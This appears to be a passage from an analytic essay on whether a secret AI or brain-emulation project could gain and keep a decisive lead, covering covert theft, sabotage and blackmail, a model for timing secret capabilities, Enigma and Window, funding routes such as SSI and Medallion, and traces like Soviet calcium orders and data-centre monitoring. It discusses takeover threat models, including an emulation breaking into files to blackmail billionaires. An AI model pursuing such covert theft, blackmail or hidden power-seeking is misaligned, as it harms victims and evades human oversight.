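Secrecy before a battle can also keep an army from learning to use its own weapon well. France developed the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun, so secretly in the 1860s that its army had little opportunity to work out how to use it, and Mahnken says it made little difference in the Franco-Prussian War. Holmes says that crews won't get the best out of any secret weapon if they never practise with it under realistic conditions. Mahnken adds that technological surprise has rarely if ever decided a war, so a leader counting on a decisive strategic advantage would need its technology to be an exception.

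### Taking things covertly

Theft, sabotage and blackmail can all hurt a victim without showing him the technology behind them.

| Method | Who finds out | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Open threat | The target and anyone it tells | What the weapon can do, who owns it and what the owner wants |
| Open battle | Everyone who is watching | How well the weapon works, and perhaps how, from wreckage |
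| Theft | The victim, if he notices | That someone got in, and perhaps how |
| Sabotage | Nobody, if the damage looks like an accident | How the tool works, if the victim finds it |
| Blackmail of one person | That person and anyone he confides in | That the blackmailer can harm him, but not necessarily by what means |

Unlike other threats, blackmail can be backed with a copy of the victim's own letters, which gives him the proof he needs without revealing anything about the emulation that broke into his files. This makes Shulman's idea of threatening individual billionaires much safer for a secret project than threatening a government. The difficulty is the size of the payments. A billionaire who suddenly gives $3 billion to an unknown firm has to explain himself to bankers, lawyers and relatives, and if he would rather face the scandal than pay, he can go to the police.

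Unlike a threat, theft doesn't have to convince anyone. A thief who copies a design leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice for years. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) describes Chinese military hackers whose targets often caught them, but who carried on because many other targets hadn't updated their defences. Discovery did bring political hostility, but a state can tolerate that more easily than a private firm can, because the police can go to a firm's offices.

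Sabotage brings in no resources, but it can lengthen a lead by delaying a rival. Stuxnet, a computer worm, temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. It ran some of them too fast in short bursts, damaging but not destroying them, and made the control panel show normal readings. It went undetected for 17 months, and Axelrod and Iliev estimate that it delayed Iran by about six months. Then the worm accidentally spread beyond the plant. People responsible for power grids and factories elsewhere learned that this kind of attack was possible, and anyone with a copy could study the code.

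### When to use a secret capability

Robert Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, noticed that double agents, broken codes and new weapons present the same problem. Each can surprise an opponent, but using it risks revealing it, so its owner must decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important. He also suggested that better technology for observing opponents may increase the potential for surprise and deception. That seems right if people who trust their satellites are easier to fool by staging something for the satellites to photograph.

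Axelrod and Iliev adapted his model to computer attacks. Once a year, the owner learns how much is at stake that year. He doesn't know future stakes, but he knows how likely each level is. The model has these quantities:

- Stealth, S, is the probability that the capability will still work next year if he uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the probability that it will still work next year if he doesn't use it.
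- The discount factor, w, is the value today of a payoff of 1 next year.
- The threshold, T, is the lowest level of stakes, s, at which he will use it.
- G(T) is his average gain on the occasions when he does.

The value of the capability, V, is then

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

If the stakes reach the threshold, the owner collects the gain and keeps whatever future value survives use. Otherwise he keeps whatever survives another year of waiting. Solving for V gives

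V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) ÷ [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Suppose a roll of a die sets the stakes, so that each number from 1 to 6 is equally likely, with w = 0.9 and S = 0.2. An owner with a threshold of 3 acts in two years out of three and gains 4.5 on average when he does. If P = 0.8, the top of the fraction is 3 and the bottom is 0.28 + 0.36 = 0.64, so the capability is worth 4.69. The same calculation for every threshold, and for a more durable secret with P = 0.98, gives these values:

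| Threshold | Value if P = 0.8 | Value if P = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (always use it) | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 4.57 | 4.74 |
| 3 | **4.69** | 5.12 |
| 4 | 4.55 | **5.33** |
| 5 | 3.99 | 5.21 |
| 6 | 2.70 | 4.26 |

The best threshold for using the capability rises from 3 to 4 when the secret is more likely to last if unused. Greater stealth lowers it. If P stays at 0.8 and S rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the owner should use the capability every year, because using it is hardly riskier than leaving it unused.

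A critic on a University of Kent blog objected that the model requires users to guess some probabilities and measure things that nobody can measure. This is fair, but in the die example a bad guess makes little difference. An owner with P = 0.98 who chooses a threshold of 3 instead of 4 loses about 4% of the value. Mistakes matter more when a few occasions have much higher stakes than the rest. If P is again 0.8 and the six levels of stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner should wait for stakes of 16 or more. If he used the capability every year instead, he would lose about a quarter of its value.

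Axelrod and Iliev think China made the mistake of using its control of rare earths too soon. In 2010 it controlled 97% of the world's exports of these materials, which electronics manufacturers need. After Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing trawler, China stopped exporting them, and Japan released him within three days. Stopping exports made China's threat convincing, but it also showed other countries how much they depended on China. Japan, the United States and others, which had willingly closed their own plants because Chinese supplies were cheaper, then invested in production elsewhere. If China had waited, it could probably have kept its hold for years and used it in a more serious dispute.

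For a technological leader, persistence is the chance that a year will pass without a rival making the same discovery or hearing of it. If dozens of projects are close, as Hanson expected, persistence is low and the leader should act on modest opportunities. But the model leaves out how the leader uses its gains. A leader that steals enough to pay for its next stage may soon have a better secret, and then it matters less that rivals know the old one. Small thefts don't help in this way if they expose the leader before it has stolen enough to pay for that stage.

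### Enigma

During the Second World War the German armed forces enciphered much of their radio traffic with a machine called Enigma. Polish mathematicians first broke it in 1932 and shared their methods with Britain and France in July 1939. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park were regularly reading German air force messages in 1940, and naval ones from mid-1941.

The Germans could have changed their machines or procedures at any time, so Allied commanders needed another explanation for everything they did with the decrypts. British intelligence at first passed some decrypts off as reports from a spy called Boniface. In the Mediterranean, the British often sent an aircraft over a convoy whose route they had read before attacking it, so that the crews would think the aircraft had found them.

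They also left some opportunities unused. In June 1941 the Admiralty knew the positions of a group of German supply ships in the Atlantic, and by the usual account it decided to spare two of them in case the loss of the whole group looked suspicious. British warships then came across both by chance, and neither escaped. The German navy investigated its ciphers more than once during the war and kept concluding that Enigma was sound. (Historians reject the popular story that Churchill let German bombers destroy Coventry in November 1940 to protect the secret. The decrypts had not clearly identified the target.)

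In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the cover stories raised stealth but couldn't affect persistence. In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic submarines a version of Enigma with a fourth rotor, without knowing that anyone had broken the old one. Bletchley Park couldn't read the submarines' messages again until December, so the Allies lost any use of them they had been saving for that year.

The decrypts were useful only while the Germans didn't know about them, so Britain couldn't use them to make threats. If Churchill had told Hitler that Britain was reading his messages, Hitler might not have believed it, and if he had, the Germans would soon have made their messages unreadable. Either way, he would have had no reason to surrender anything. The decrypts helped the Allies make better use of ships and aircraft they already had, but a technological leader that lacks resources can't use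 this kind of capability to demand them.

### Window

"Window" was the British code name for strips of metal foil that bombers dropped to jam radar. Each strip was about half as long as the radar's wavelength, so it reflected the signal strongly. A cloud of strips hid the aircraft among false echoes.

Britain could have used Window, strips dropped from aircraft to confuse radar, in 1942. It held back for more than a year, mainly because German bombers could have used the same method against British radar. No cover story could have protected the secret, because the strips would be lying in German fields the next morning and any engineer who picked one up would understand how it worked.

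German engineers had already had the same idea and had tested their foil, called Düppel, by 1942. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, restricted further work for fear that the British would find out, so both sides were making sacrifices to hide the method from an enemy who already knew it.

By the summer of 1943 Britain had many more bombers to protect and less to fear from German ones. It first used Window, foil strips that jammed German radar, over Hamburg on the night of 24 July and lost 12 of 791 aircraft. At the loss rate of about 5% typical of raids on Germany that spring, it would have lost about 40. German bombers were dropping foil over Britain before the end of the year. By early 1944 many German night fighters had a new radar on a wavelength that the strips didn't jam. That March Britain lost 95 bombers in one raid on Nuremberg, though a bright moon and a poor choice of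 route also contributed.

Window would have been a better basis for a threat than Enigma decrypts. The Germans would have been easy to convince because their own tests had shown what foil could do. In general, a rival with its own project is more likely than an outsider to believe a leader's claims, and has less to learn from them.

The British most feared imitation, which Axelrod and Iliev's model leaves out. In the model, an owner whose secret gets out can no longer use the capability. Britain had to consider that Germany would start using it too. An emulation would remain much more useful after exposure than a clandestine capability would, but for the same reason it would be just as useful to a rival who copied it. A leader should therefore wait for higher stakes than the formula recommends, unless it thinks its rivals are about to have the technology anyway.

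## Can the next stage be paid for without selling or threatening?

Britain could leave its foil strips unused for a year because it had other ways of paying for the war. A leader that puts its discovery aside gets no money from it, so it needs money that doesn't come from customers or victims. It can ask a state or a rich backer for funds, win money in financial markets, try to make what it needs, or wait.

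The growth equation in Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* shows what waiting costs. Let s be the project's stock of knowledge, counted in researcher-years, h its hardware, and e(s) the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h × e(s)

and the time needed to get from one level of knowledge, s₀, to a higher one, s₁, is

t = (1/h) × ∫ ds/e(s), taken from s₀ to s₁

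Hardware is outside the integral, so ten times as much hardware cuts the time to a tenth, whatever the shape of e. A project that would take ten years on its own computers would take one year with ten times as many. A leader ten years ahead could therefore finish first without buying more. Hanson expected a lead of about one year, and to finish within that year the leader would have to get nine-tenths of the hardware from elsewhere. The equation leaves out experiments that adding researchers can't speed up.

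### Money from a state

The United States spent about $2 billion, or about $35 billion at today's prices, on the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. Most members of Congress who voted for the money didn't know what it was for.

At first Congress did not have to vote separately on money for the atomic bomb. President Roosevelt had discretionary funds, and the Army drew on money that Congress had already granted for broad purposes such as "expediting production". By early 1944 the project needed more than these sources could provide. On 18 February the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and the science administrator Vannevar Bush explained the bomb to the three most senior leaders of the House of Representatives, who agreed to pass the money inside the military budget without debate. Officials briefed four senators in June, and briefing these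 seven legislators, out of 531, was enough to secure the money.

Other members of Congress noticed signs of the secret project. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led a committee that looked for waste in war spending, asked about a large plant in Washington State. Stimson asked him to leave it alone, and he did. He learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Early that year Congressman Albert Engel threatened to question the spending in the House, and the Army eventually took him and four colleagues to see the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

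The money for the bomb was easy to hide because it was less than 1% of the roughly $300 billion the United States spent on the war. Legislators were also used to approving military requests without explanations. Hiding such spending is harder in peacetime. The United States now spends a little over $100 billion a year on intelligence and publishes the total but few of the details, so it could probably hide a project costing several billion dollars. It could hardly hide one costing $50 billion without cutting much of its existing intelligence work.

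Hiding the Manhattan Project's funding from Congress protected it from domestic critics and newspapers, but not from the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the project. A private firm that asks a state for money also risks being nationalised.

### Money from private backers

Shulman wanted the project to approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives, more for their server farms than for their money, and he thought it could stay anonymous while doing so. But anyone who was convinced by the demonstration would know that somebody had an emulation, so anonymity would hide only the project's identity.

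The project is much less likely to leak if it approaches people one at a time and stops at the first who agrees. Suppose each person approached has a 5% chance of telling somebody else. If the project contacts thirty people at once, the chance that all of them keep quiet is only 21%. If it contacts them one at a time and one in four agrees, it will need four approaches on average and has an 83% chance of avoiding a leak. These percentages are invented, but asking fewer people lowers the risk whatever the real figures are.

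Shulman's list has also become less attractive since 2008. Most of the chief executives with the largest server farms now run AI developers or own shares in them, so the project would be explaining its breakthrough to a rival. A chief executive also can't lend out a tenth of his company's servers without engineers and directors asking what is running on them.

Safe Superintelligence has tested whether investors will pay for research they can't see. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, founded the company with two partners in June 2024. According to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, citing the Wall Street Journal, the company planned to release nothing until it had superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field. It had about 20 employees in early 2025 and discouraged them from mentioning it on LinkedIn. Job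 candidates had to put their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, before entering the office.

SSI raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in September 2024. A few months later it was raising about $2 billion more at a $30 billion valuation, and Fortune (2025) noted that it had no revenue. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that even the investors had seen little of the research.

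Backers who haven't seen a breakthrough can't leak it, so theirs is the safest outside money a secret project can get. Sutskever's backers were apparently paying for his record, which includes work on some of the most influential AI systems of the past fifteen years. A leader without such a record would have to show backers something. Rivals also couldn't infer much from Sutskever's fundraising, since he could have raised the money with or without a breakthrough.

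They could infer more in July 2026, when the chipmaker Nvidia invested in SSI. Nvidia said it decided on the partnership after getting unusual access to SSI's "closely guarded" research, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever's AI venture*. Bloomberg put the investment at $5 billion. Nvidia knows the field well, so its decision to invest so much after seeing the research suggests that SSI had something promising. Sutskever also said publicly that the research was worth scaling up.

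The announcement revealed other details. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* reports that SSI's computing capacity would grow tenfold, that it had until then relied mainly on Google's chips, and that the research concerned neglected aspects of how the human brain works. The article also notes that the deal helps Nvidia compete with Google, which also supplies AI chips. Nvidia therefore had a reason to pay for the partnership even if the research had only moderately impressed it, so a rival can't tell how much of the $5 billion was for the ideas.

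Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total SSI had raised by late August at $7 billion. The reported rounds add up to $8 billion, or $7 billion if the $2 billion round included the first $1 billion. Globes also reported that SSI might soon show its first product. If it does, SSI will have stayed out of the market for a little over two years, as the best-funded company to attempt this.

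SSI has shown that a famous researcher can raise several billion dollars while keeping his method secret. But nobody outside the company can tell whether it has a technological lead, so its fundraising doesn't show that a developer can raise this much while keeping such a lead secret.

### Money from financial markets

A trader who predicts prices well can make money without telling anybody how. Renaissance Technologies, the hedge fund that Shulman cited for its secrecy, has done this for decades. The mathematician James Simons founded it, and its Medallion fund trades on statistical patterns, using methods that are still secret. The journalist Gregory Zuckerman put Medallion's average return from 1988 to 2018 at about 66% a year before fees.

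Renaissance closed its Medallion fund to outside investors long ago. It keeps Medallion at around $10 billion and pays out the profits instead of reinvesting them all, because bigger trades would move prices against the fund. At a 66% annual return, a fund of that size earns about $6.6 billion a year. A leader that began with $100 million and earned the same return would need about nine years to reach $10 billion, after which its profits would stop growing.

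Trading reveals much less than selling, although brokers and exchanges see the orders and tax officials see the profits. A Senate subcommittee examined the tax arrangements of Renaissance's Medallion fund in 2014. The fund's success is well known in finance, so Renaissance has kept only the method secret. But a project whose emulated analysts picked shares would look to outsiders like another firm that had hired clever mathematicians, and rivals in AI or neuroscience would have little reason to look further.

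The leader could also bet on its own discovery, as Bostrom's remark about market-moving technologies suggests. It might buy shares in computer manufacturers before anyone else learns that emulation works. But the shares rise only when other investors find out, so most of the profit comes when the secret is exposed. That is too late for a leader that needs the money to finish the next stage before exposure, but it would help one that can finish after exposure and before its rivals catch up.

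The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer used its business to pay for AI research. Liang Wenfeng and his partners ran it from Hangzhou, and in 2021 it managed more than 100 billion yuan, about $15 billion. Most of that belonged to clients, so the firm could spend only its fees and its own profits. It still bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which at around $10,000 each would have cost about $100 million. In 2023 Liang founded DeepSeek, an AI developer that could start with High-Flyer's money and computers without first finding customers.

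DeepSeek published its models and detailed descriptions of how it had built them. Most foreign investors still overlooked it until January 2025, when they noticed how good and how cheap its models were, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day. High-Flyer's case shows that trading can fund a serious AI developer for some years, and that outsiders can overlook even a developer that publishes its work. It is weaker evidence that trading can pay for a lead, because DeepSeek was catching up with American companies and could learn from what they had already shown to be possible.

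### Making everything at home

A project that could build its own machines from common materials would not need outside funding. Whether a small group could do this was one of the main disagreements in the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky collected.

Yudkowsky argues that UberTool, Hanson's imaginary company that hoards its inventions, is limited because it still buys chips and electricity. Its secret inventions can't make these better or cheaper as long as outsiders produce them, so its progress compounds only in the work it does itself. In his view, advanced nanotechnology would remove this limit. A factory that assembles products atom by atom could use almost any material around it, build solar cells for its energy, and make more factories. The group that owned it could cut itself off from the world economy and keep all the gains.

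He then imagined a hundred groups racing to build such a factory, with one succeeding a week before the rest. By one estimate he cited, some self-copying machines could spread over the Earth in two days. But he raised two objections. The winning group would still have to design weapons or some other means of control before it could rule the world. And a factory might be only partly self-copying, making 50% or 99% of itself but still needing an expensive chip from outside, so several countries could approach full self-sufficiency together. He was willing to believe that development would be gradual and that nobody would get a sudden advantage.

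Yudkowsky was more worried about emulations that arrived when nanotechnology already existed. At 10,000 times human speed, they would do about a year's work in fifty minutes. He guessed that a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity might be enough to run more emulations than there were human researchers. His numbers depend on hardware that still doesn't exist, but if he was right, the leader's purchases would be too small for any banker to notice.

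Hanson replied by reposting parts of his essay *Dreams of Autarky* (1999). *Dreams of Autarky* argues that futurists consistently expect too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. People became rich through a worldwide division of labour, in which specialists who work near each other improve their specialities faster. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade do too, and they stay far ahead. In the past, smaller isolated regions grew more slowly.

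Hanson applied this to nanotechnology. Manufacturing took about 15% of economic output, and the physical equipment for it about 5%. He argued that control over atoms would directly make only the equipment cheap. A factory that could build anything would also have to automate quality control, waste disposal and recovery from errors, which required much better AI than anyone had. He added that the world had never seen a technology that a small group could improve by itself until it was strong enough to take over.

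Hanson suggested that people picture self-sufficient communities because their ancestors lived in small tribes. This psychological explanation may be true, but it isn't evidence against any particular machine. His economic argument is better, though it is mainly about what people will choose. He accepted that high levels of self-sufficiency are physically possible but doubted that the benefits would exceed the costs. Self-sufficiency gives a secret project a benefit that ordinary firms don't get, so the project might put up with an inefficient factory. But a project that makes its own chips badly will be slow, and rivals who buy good ones may reach the next stage first.

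Yudkowsky had originally agreed with much of this. In *Re: Dreams of Autarky*, a mailing-list reply to the essay, Yudkowsky (1999) put the minimum size for a sudden takeover at a small country or a very large laboratory, and thought a large country more likely. He thought a small laboratory could manage it only if AI could already do part of the design work when the nanotechnology breakthrough came. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much of the design and engineering a machine can do. Developments since then have favoured Yudkowsky on that question but Hanson on manufacturing. AI developers depend on a handful of companies for advanced chips, and no developer is close to making its own from raw materials.

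Partial self-sufficiency would still help a leader with limited funds. If a factory makes 90% of its own equipment by value, each dollar spent outside yields ten dollars' worth of equipment. At 99%, it yields a hundred dollars' worth. SSI's $7 billion would then yield equipment worth $700 billion, ignoring raw materials and the cost of design. The leader would have to buy the remaining 1% openly, but a firm that orders $7 billion of chips attracts much less attention than one that orders a hundred times as much.

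### Whether a developer that doesn't sell falls behind

All these sources bring in less than a successful product would. In 2019, in the comments on Daniel Kokotajlo's essay, Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano argued about whether this matters.

Both assumed that AI would speed up economic growth to between ten and a hundred times its pace in the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in this period. They would get huge investments or become state projects, keep their discoveries to themselves and go on using everybody else's published research. He thought they could continue this way for about five years, since AI companies already went years without a profit. His example was DeepMind, which he said was losing about a billion dollars a year for its parent company.

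Christiano objected that a firm lets others use its inventions because they pay, and it can spend the money on inventing more. A project that refuses the money soon has fewer inventions than its competitors. If its technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it could take over the world by selling products. Kokotajlo doubted this, because a company that sells on that scale eventually attracts attention, and then somebody nationalises, taxes or copies it. Christiano allowed that leaks, spying and imperfect markets could weaken his argument, but he thought the basic reason for selling still held.

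Kokotajlo replied that Christiano was right only in the long run. For a few years, investors or a rich parent company can provide the money that sales would have.

How many years depends on how fast the sellers grow. Take a hoarder that raises $10 billion at the start and spends $2 billion a year on research, and a seller that spends $1 billion in its first year and increases its spending as revenue grows. The table gives the total that each has spent, in billions of dollars:

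| Developer | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoarder, $2 billion a year | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Seller growing 20% a year | 1 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| Seller doubling every year | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| Seller quadrupling every year | 1 | 5 | 21 | 85 | 341 |

The hoarder's money lasts as long as Kokotajlo needs against the slow seller. A seller that doubles its budget every year overtakes the hoarder in the third year, and one that quadruples it does so in the second. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest in the world both men had assumed. Wei Dai made a similar point in the same discussion. He expected AI research driving such rapid growth to absorb at least a tenth of economic output, and he couldn't see even Google investing that much without seeking short-term profits.

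Kokotajlo found this quite persuasive. He admitted that in a boom, the people who can afford to fund a leading project one year would be much poorer than those who could fund it the next. A project that relied on the earlier funders would still have the most ideas, but its lead would shrink as its funding fell relative to that of other projects.

He then suggested a state, which can tax the whole growing economy and give the money to a single project that hoards its discoveries. If the AI industry takes in $100 billion and doubles every year, a 5% tax yields $5 billion in the first year, $10 billion in the second and $80 billion in the fifth. The project's budget grows as fast as the sellers' revenue, even though the project sells nothing. In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo reports with some surprise that Christiano had agreed that a major power might pull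 ahead of the others technologically and eventually win a war easily. Christiano's objection was to the idea that companies and other small groups could do the same.

The tax solves the problem of growth but makes the budget harder to hide. Roosevelt's officials hid spending that came to less than 1% of the cost of a war. But a project that takes a fixed share of a booming industry soon becomes one of the largest items in the government's accounts.

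Kokotajlo's argument for private funding has a different weakness. The same *Review* says a project can lengthen its lead by being known as the leader, because this attracts talent and investment. A project that hides its lead loses this advantage, so it has to raise money on its founders' reputation, as SSI did, or show its results to a few investors and hope they keep quiet.

The two men also disagreed about what drives progress in AI. Kokotajlo thought it came mostly from a small number of exceptional people talking face to face, in which case a hoarder doesn't need much revenue. Christiano gave more weight to computers, energy and data, which cost money. SSI is probably the best case for Kokotajlo's view, with a tiny staff, a famous researcher and an unusual idea. Its early research may have depended on insight, but after two years it needed ten times as many computers for its next stage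 and took a very large investment to get them.

### Selling one model and keeping a better one

DeepMind was a weaker example of funding research without sales than it looked, because its parent, Alphabet, could use advertising revenue to pay for research that brought in nothing. An AI developer can similarly fund its research by selling an older model and keeping the best one for its researchers. The revenue answers Christiano's objection, and rivals can test only the older model.

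Competition limits how much the developer can hold back, because customers will compare the model on sale with the best one that rivals offer. A developer that is twelve months ahead could sell a ten-month-old model and still be two months ahead of its rivals' products. A developer that is three months ahead has to release each new model within three months or lose customers. Sales of older models can therefore fund a developer while it keeps a newer one secret, but only for as long as its lead, unless customers have a reason to stay with a worse product. The developer also gives up revenue from customers who would pay more for the better model.

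In 2026 two developers withheld their most capable systems. One of them, Anthropic, restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, chiefly because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. But Anthropic announced the model, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published an estimate that it could succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. A rival without access could therefore know that the model existed and roughly how capable it was.

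On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Mathematicians at rival companies can verify much of the model's work without being able to give it their own problems.

Both companies kept their methods secret but deliberately revealed that their models existed. Anthropic wanted organisations to repair their software, and both companies benefit when customers, recruits and investors think they are ahead. These cases show that withholding a model from sale is very different from hiding it. They can't show how often developers hide models, because nobody outside would know about a model that its developer hadn't announced.

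### Quiet sums and open ones

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. That is almost $2 billion a day. The last column of the table shows how many days the four companies would take to spend each quiet sum at that rate.

| Source | Largest known scale | What outsiders learn | Days of the four firms' spending |
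|---|---|---|---|
| State: Manhattan Project | About $35 billion in all, at today's prices | A few legislators know the purpose; others see unexplained plants | 18 |
| Private backers: SSI | $7 billion in two years | Who is working on it, and that informed investors think it promising | 3.5 |
| Trading: Medallion | About $6.6 billion a year before fees | That somebody trades very well | 3.3 |
| Trading: High-Flyer's A100 chips | About $100 million | That a hedge fund has bought many chips | Little more than an hour |
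| Self-supply | No working example | Only what the project still has to buy | – |

The comparison makes secret funding look slightly less adequate than it is. Not all of the $725 billion is for AI, and much of the equipment will serve customers, which a developer keeping its lead secret doesn't have. The Manhattan Project would also look bigger as a share of the economy, since it cost nearly 1% of one year's American output, and the same share today would be about $270 billion.

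The price of the next stage matters more. Miller's demonstration of emulation needed about $3 billion of hardware, which Medallion's profits would cover in under six months. If the next stage needed $100 billion of hardware, the same profits would take fifteen years to cover it, and a leader with rivals one year behind would have to seek money from a state or start selling.

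## What gives a secret project away before it sells or threatens?

A leader that raises money without drawing attention can still reveal its project when it spends the money. Suppliers notice large orders, neighbours notice building sites, and colleagues notice when a well-known scientist stops publishing. Rivals who put these clues together may learn that a project exists long before they learn whether it has succeeded or how its technology works.

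| Trace | That the project exists | That it has succeeded | How the technology works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases of scarce inputs | Yes, if the input has few other uses | Rarely | The specifications may fit only one process |
| Construction and power use | Shows something large, but perhaps not its purpose | No, though a sudden expansion is a hint | Very little |
| Recruitment | Suggests the field | No | The recruits' specialities suggest an approach |
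| Silence in publications | Suggests it | No | No |
| Suppliers who talk | Yes, if they know the customer | Repeat orders are a hint | Only what the customer had to tell them |
| Defectors | Yes | Yes, if they worked near the results | Their own part of the work |
| Spies inside the project | Yes | Yes | Possibly everything |

### Calcium, letters and weather

After 1945, American and British intelligence officers used most of these traces to follow the Soviet atomic bomb project. Lowenhaupt describes how in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a formerly secret CIA article.

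Recruitment was the first sign of the Soviet atomic project that British intelligence noticed. In June 1945 it reported that Nikolaus Riehl, whose company had made uranium metal for the German atomic programme, had left for the Soviet Union with six colleagues. By the end of the year analysts could see that well over a hundred German technicians were joining a few good scientists there for atomic work. The scientists were famous, so analysts knew their specialities, but they didn't know what each group would do or where. Soviet officials were also hiring hundreds of Germans for unrelated programmes.

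Purchases were more informative. Soviet authorities told a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in East Germany, to make 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, enough to produce 60 tons of uranium metal. The limits they set on impurities made sense only for atomic work. The CIA then got hold of a shipping document for three freight cars of calcium bound for a post box in Elektrostal, near Moscow. Analysts concluded that a factory there was making uranium metal in quantity, and that the Soviet Union was at least trying to build a large reactor to produce plutonium.

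The Germans' letters home helped too. Soviet censors removed almost everything of interest but let people write about the weather. In 1951 British analysts compared one group's remarks with Soviet weather charts for the same days, and only one stretch of the Ural Mountains fitted them all. A train journey described in one letter helped them place the group within 20 miles of Kyshtym, the site of the reactor that had made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb.

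By then the Soviet Union had tested that bomb, in August 1949, and the test had surprised the analysts. They had known for years that the project existed and roughly how it was making its materials, but its plutonium production was much further along than they had suspected. Analysts can use calcium orders to estimate how much uranium metal a factory could make, but not to tell whether the reactor works.

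Defectors helped intelligence agencies interpret other traces. In 1950 a Soviet colonel who had handled supplies for the project gave the CIA the names of its buyers and a Moscow warehouse. The CIA used these names to work out, in 1952 and 1953, that the project's Berlin office was arranging purchases of several million square feet of fine nickel mesh a year. In an atomic programme, such mesh could only be used as a barrier for separating uranium isotopes. This was strong evidence of the project's enrichment method, but it came more than two years after the test.

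### The missing papers

In 1940 American physicists agreed to hold back papers on nuclear fission, mainly to keep them from Germany. Their absence was itself a clue, and Georgy Flerov, a 29-year-old Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, noticed it.

Flerov had a personal reason to look. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron, and no American had responded to their paper. Igor Golovin, a colleague of Flerov's supervisor, reportedly said that the lack of any response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. His account comes from the physicist Herbert York, as quoted by Ptak, a dealer in old science books.

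In 1942 Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics and concluded that there must be a secret project. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, he wrote that year to his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, with pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb. When Kurchatov didn't reply, Flerov wrote to Stalin, warning that if the West got the bomb first, there would be no time to decide who was to blame for abandoning the work.

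Flerov was right about the project, although the missing papers had another possible explanation. According to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, the Soviet Union had suspended its own nuclear research in 1941 because most of its physicists were doing other war work. American physicists might have stopped publishing for the same reason, though the timing makes this less likely, since the papers began to disappear more than a year before the United States entered the war. Flerov also couldn't tell from the silence whether the Americans had succeeded, and he learned nothing about their method. They had not yet succeeded, and their first reactor didn't run until December 1942.

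His letter may have changed very little. Nobody knows whether Stalin saw it, and Soviet spies had by then supplied a British report saying that a bomb was feasible. Merkulov (1944), in *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*, confirms that important information about the start of the American work arrived in 1942 and 1943. Stalin restarted nuclear research only on a small scale, and his police chief, Beria, worried that the British material might be a trick. Stalin had known for three years that a project existed, but he waited until Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked before he ordered a crash programme and told Kurchatov that he could have anything he asked for. This fits Hanson's view that doubt protects a leader until somebody demonstrates success.

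An AI developer's silence about its research is a weaker clue to a secret project today than it was a few years ago, because most leading developers now keep their training methods to themselves. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, OpenAI published GPT-3's design, training recipe and data in detail in 2020, and Google published how performance grows with computing power in 2022. If either had stopped publishing on a single subject then, others might have noticed. Now a rival can't infer a breakthrough from a missing paper, but it might learn more if a group of well-known researchers all stopped publishing at about the same time.

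### What outsiders can see of a data centre

Training a leading AI model takes a building full of chips, which is hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists 96 AI data centres that together have enough power for 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most power, at 1,037 megawatts. By Epoch's measure, Colossus 2 in Memphis has the computing capacity of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips.

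Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the researchers find these sites and measure them. They start with news reports and company announcements, then look at satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Developers in the United States usually need an air quality permit for the diesel generators, and the permit application may also give the number of buildings and the owner's name. Cooling is particularly useful, because the heat that a site removes depends on the electricity its chips use:

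Power of the computing equipment = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ overhead

At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. After allowing for heat from lights and power supplies, they can estimate the number of chips inside from the building's power and the chips the owner was buying at the time.

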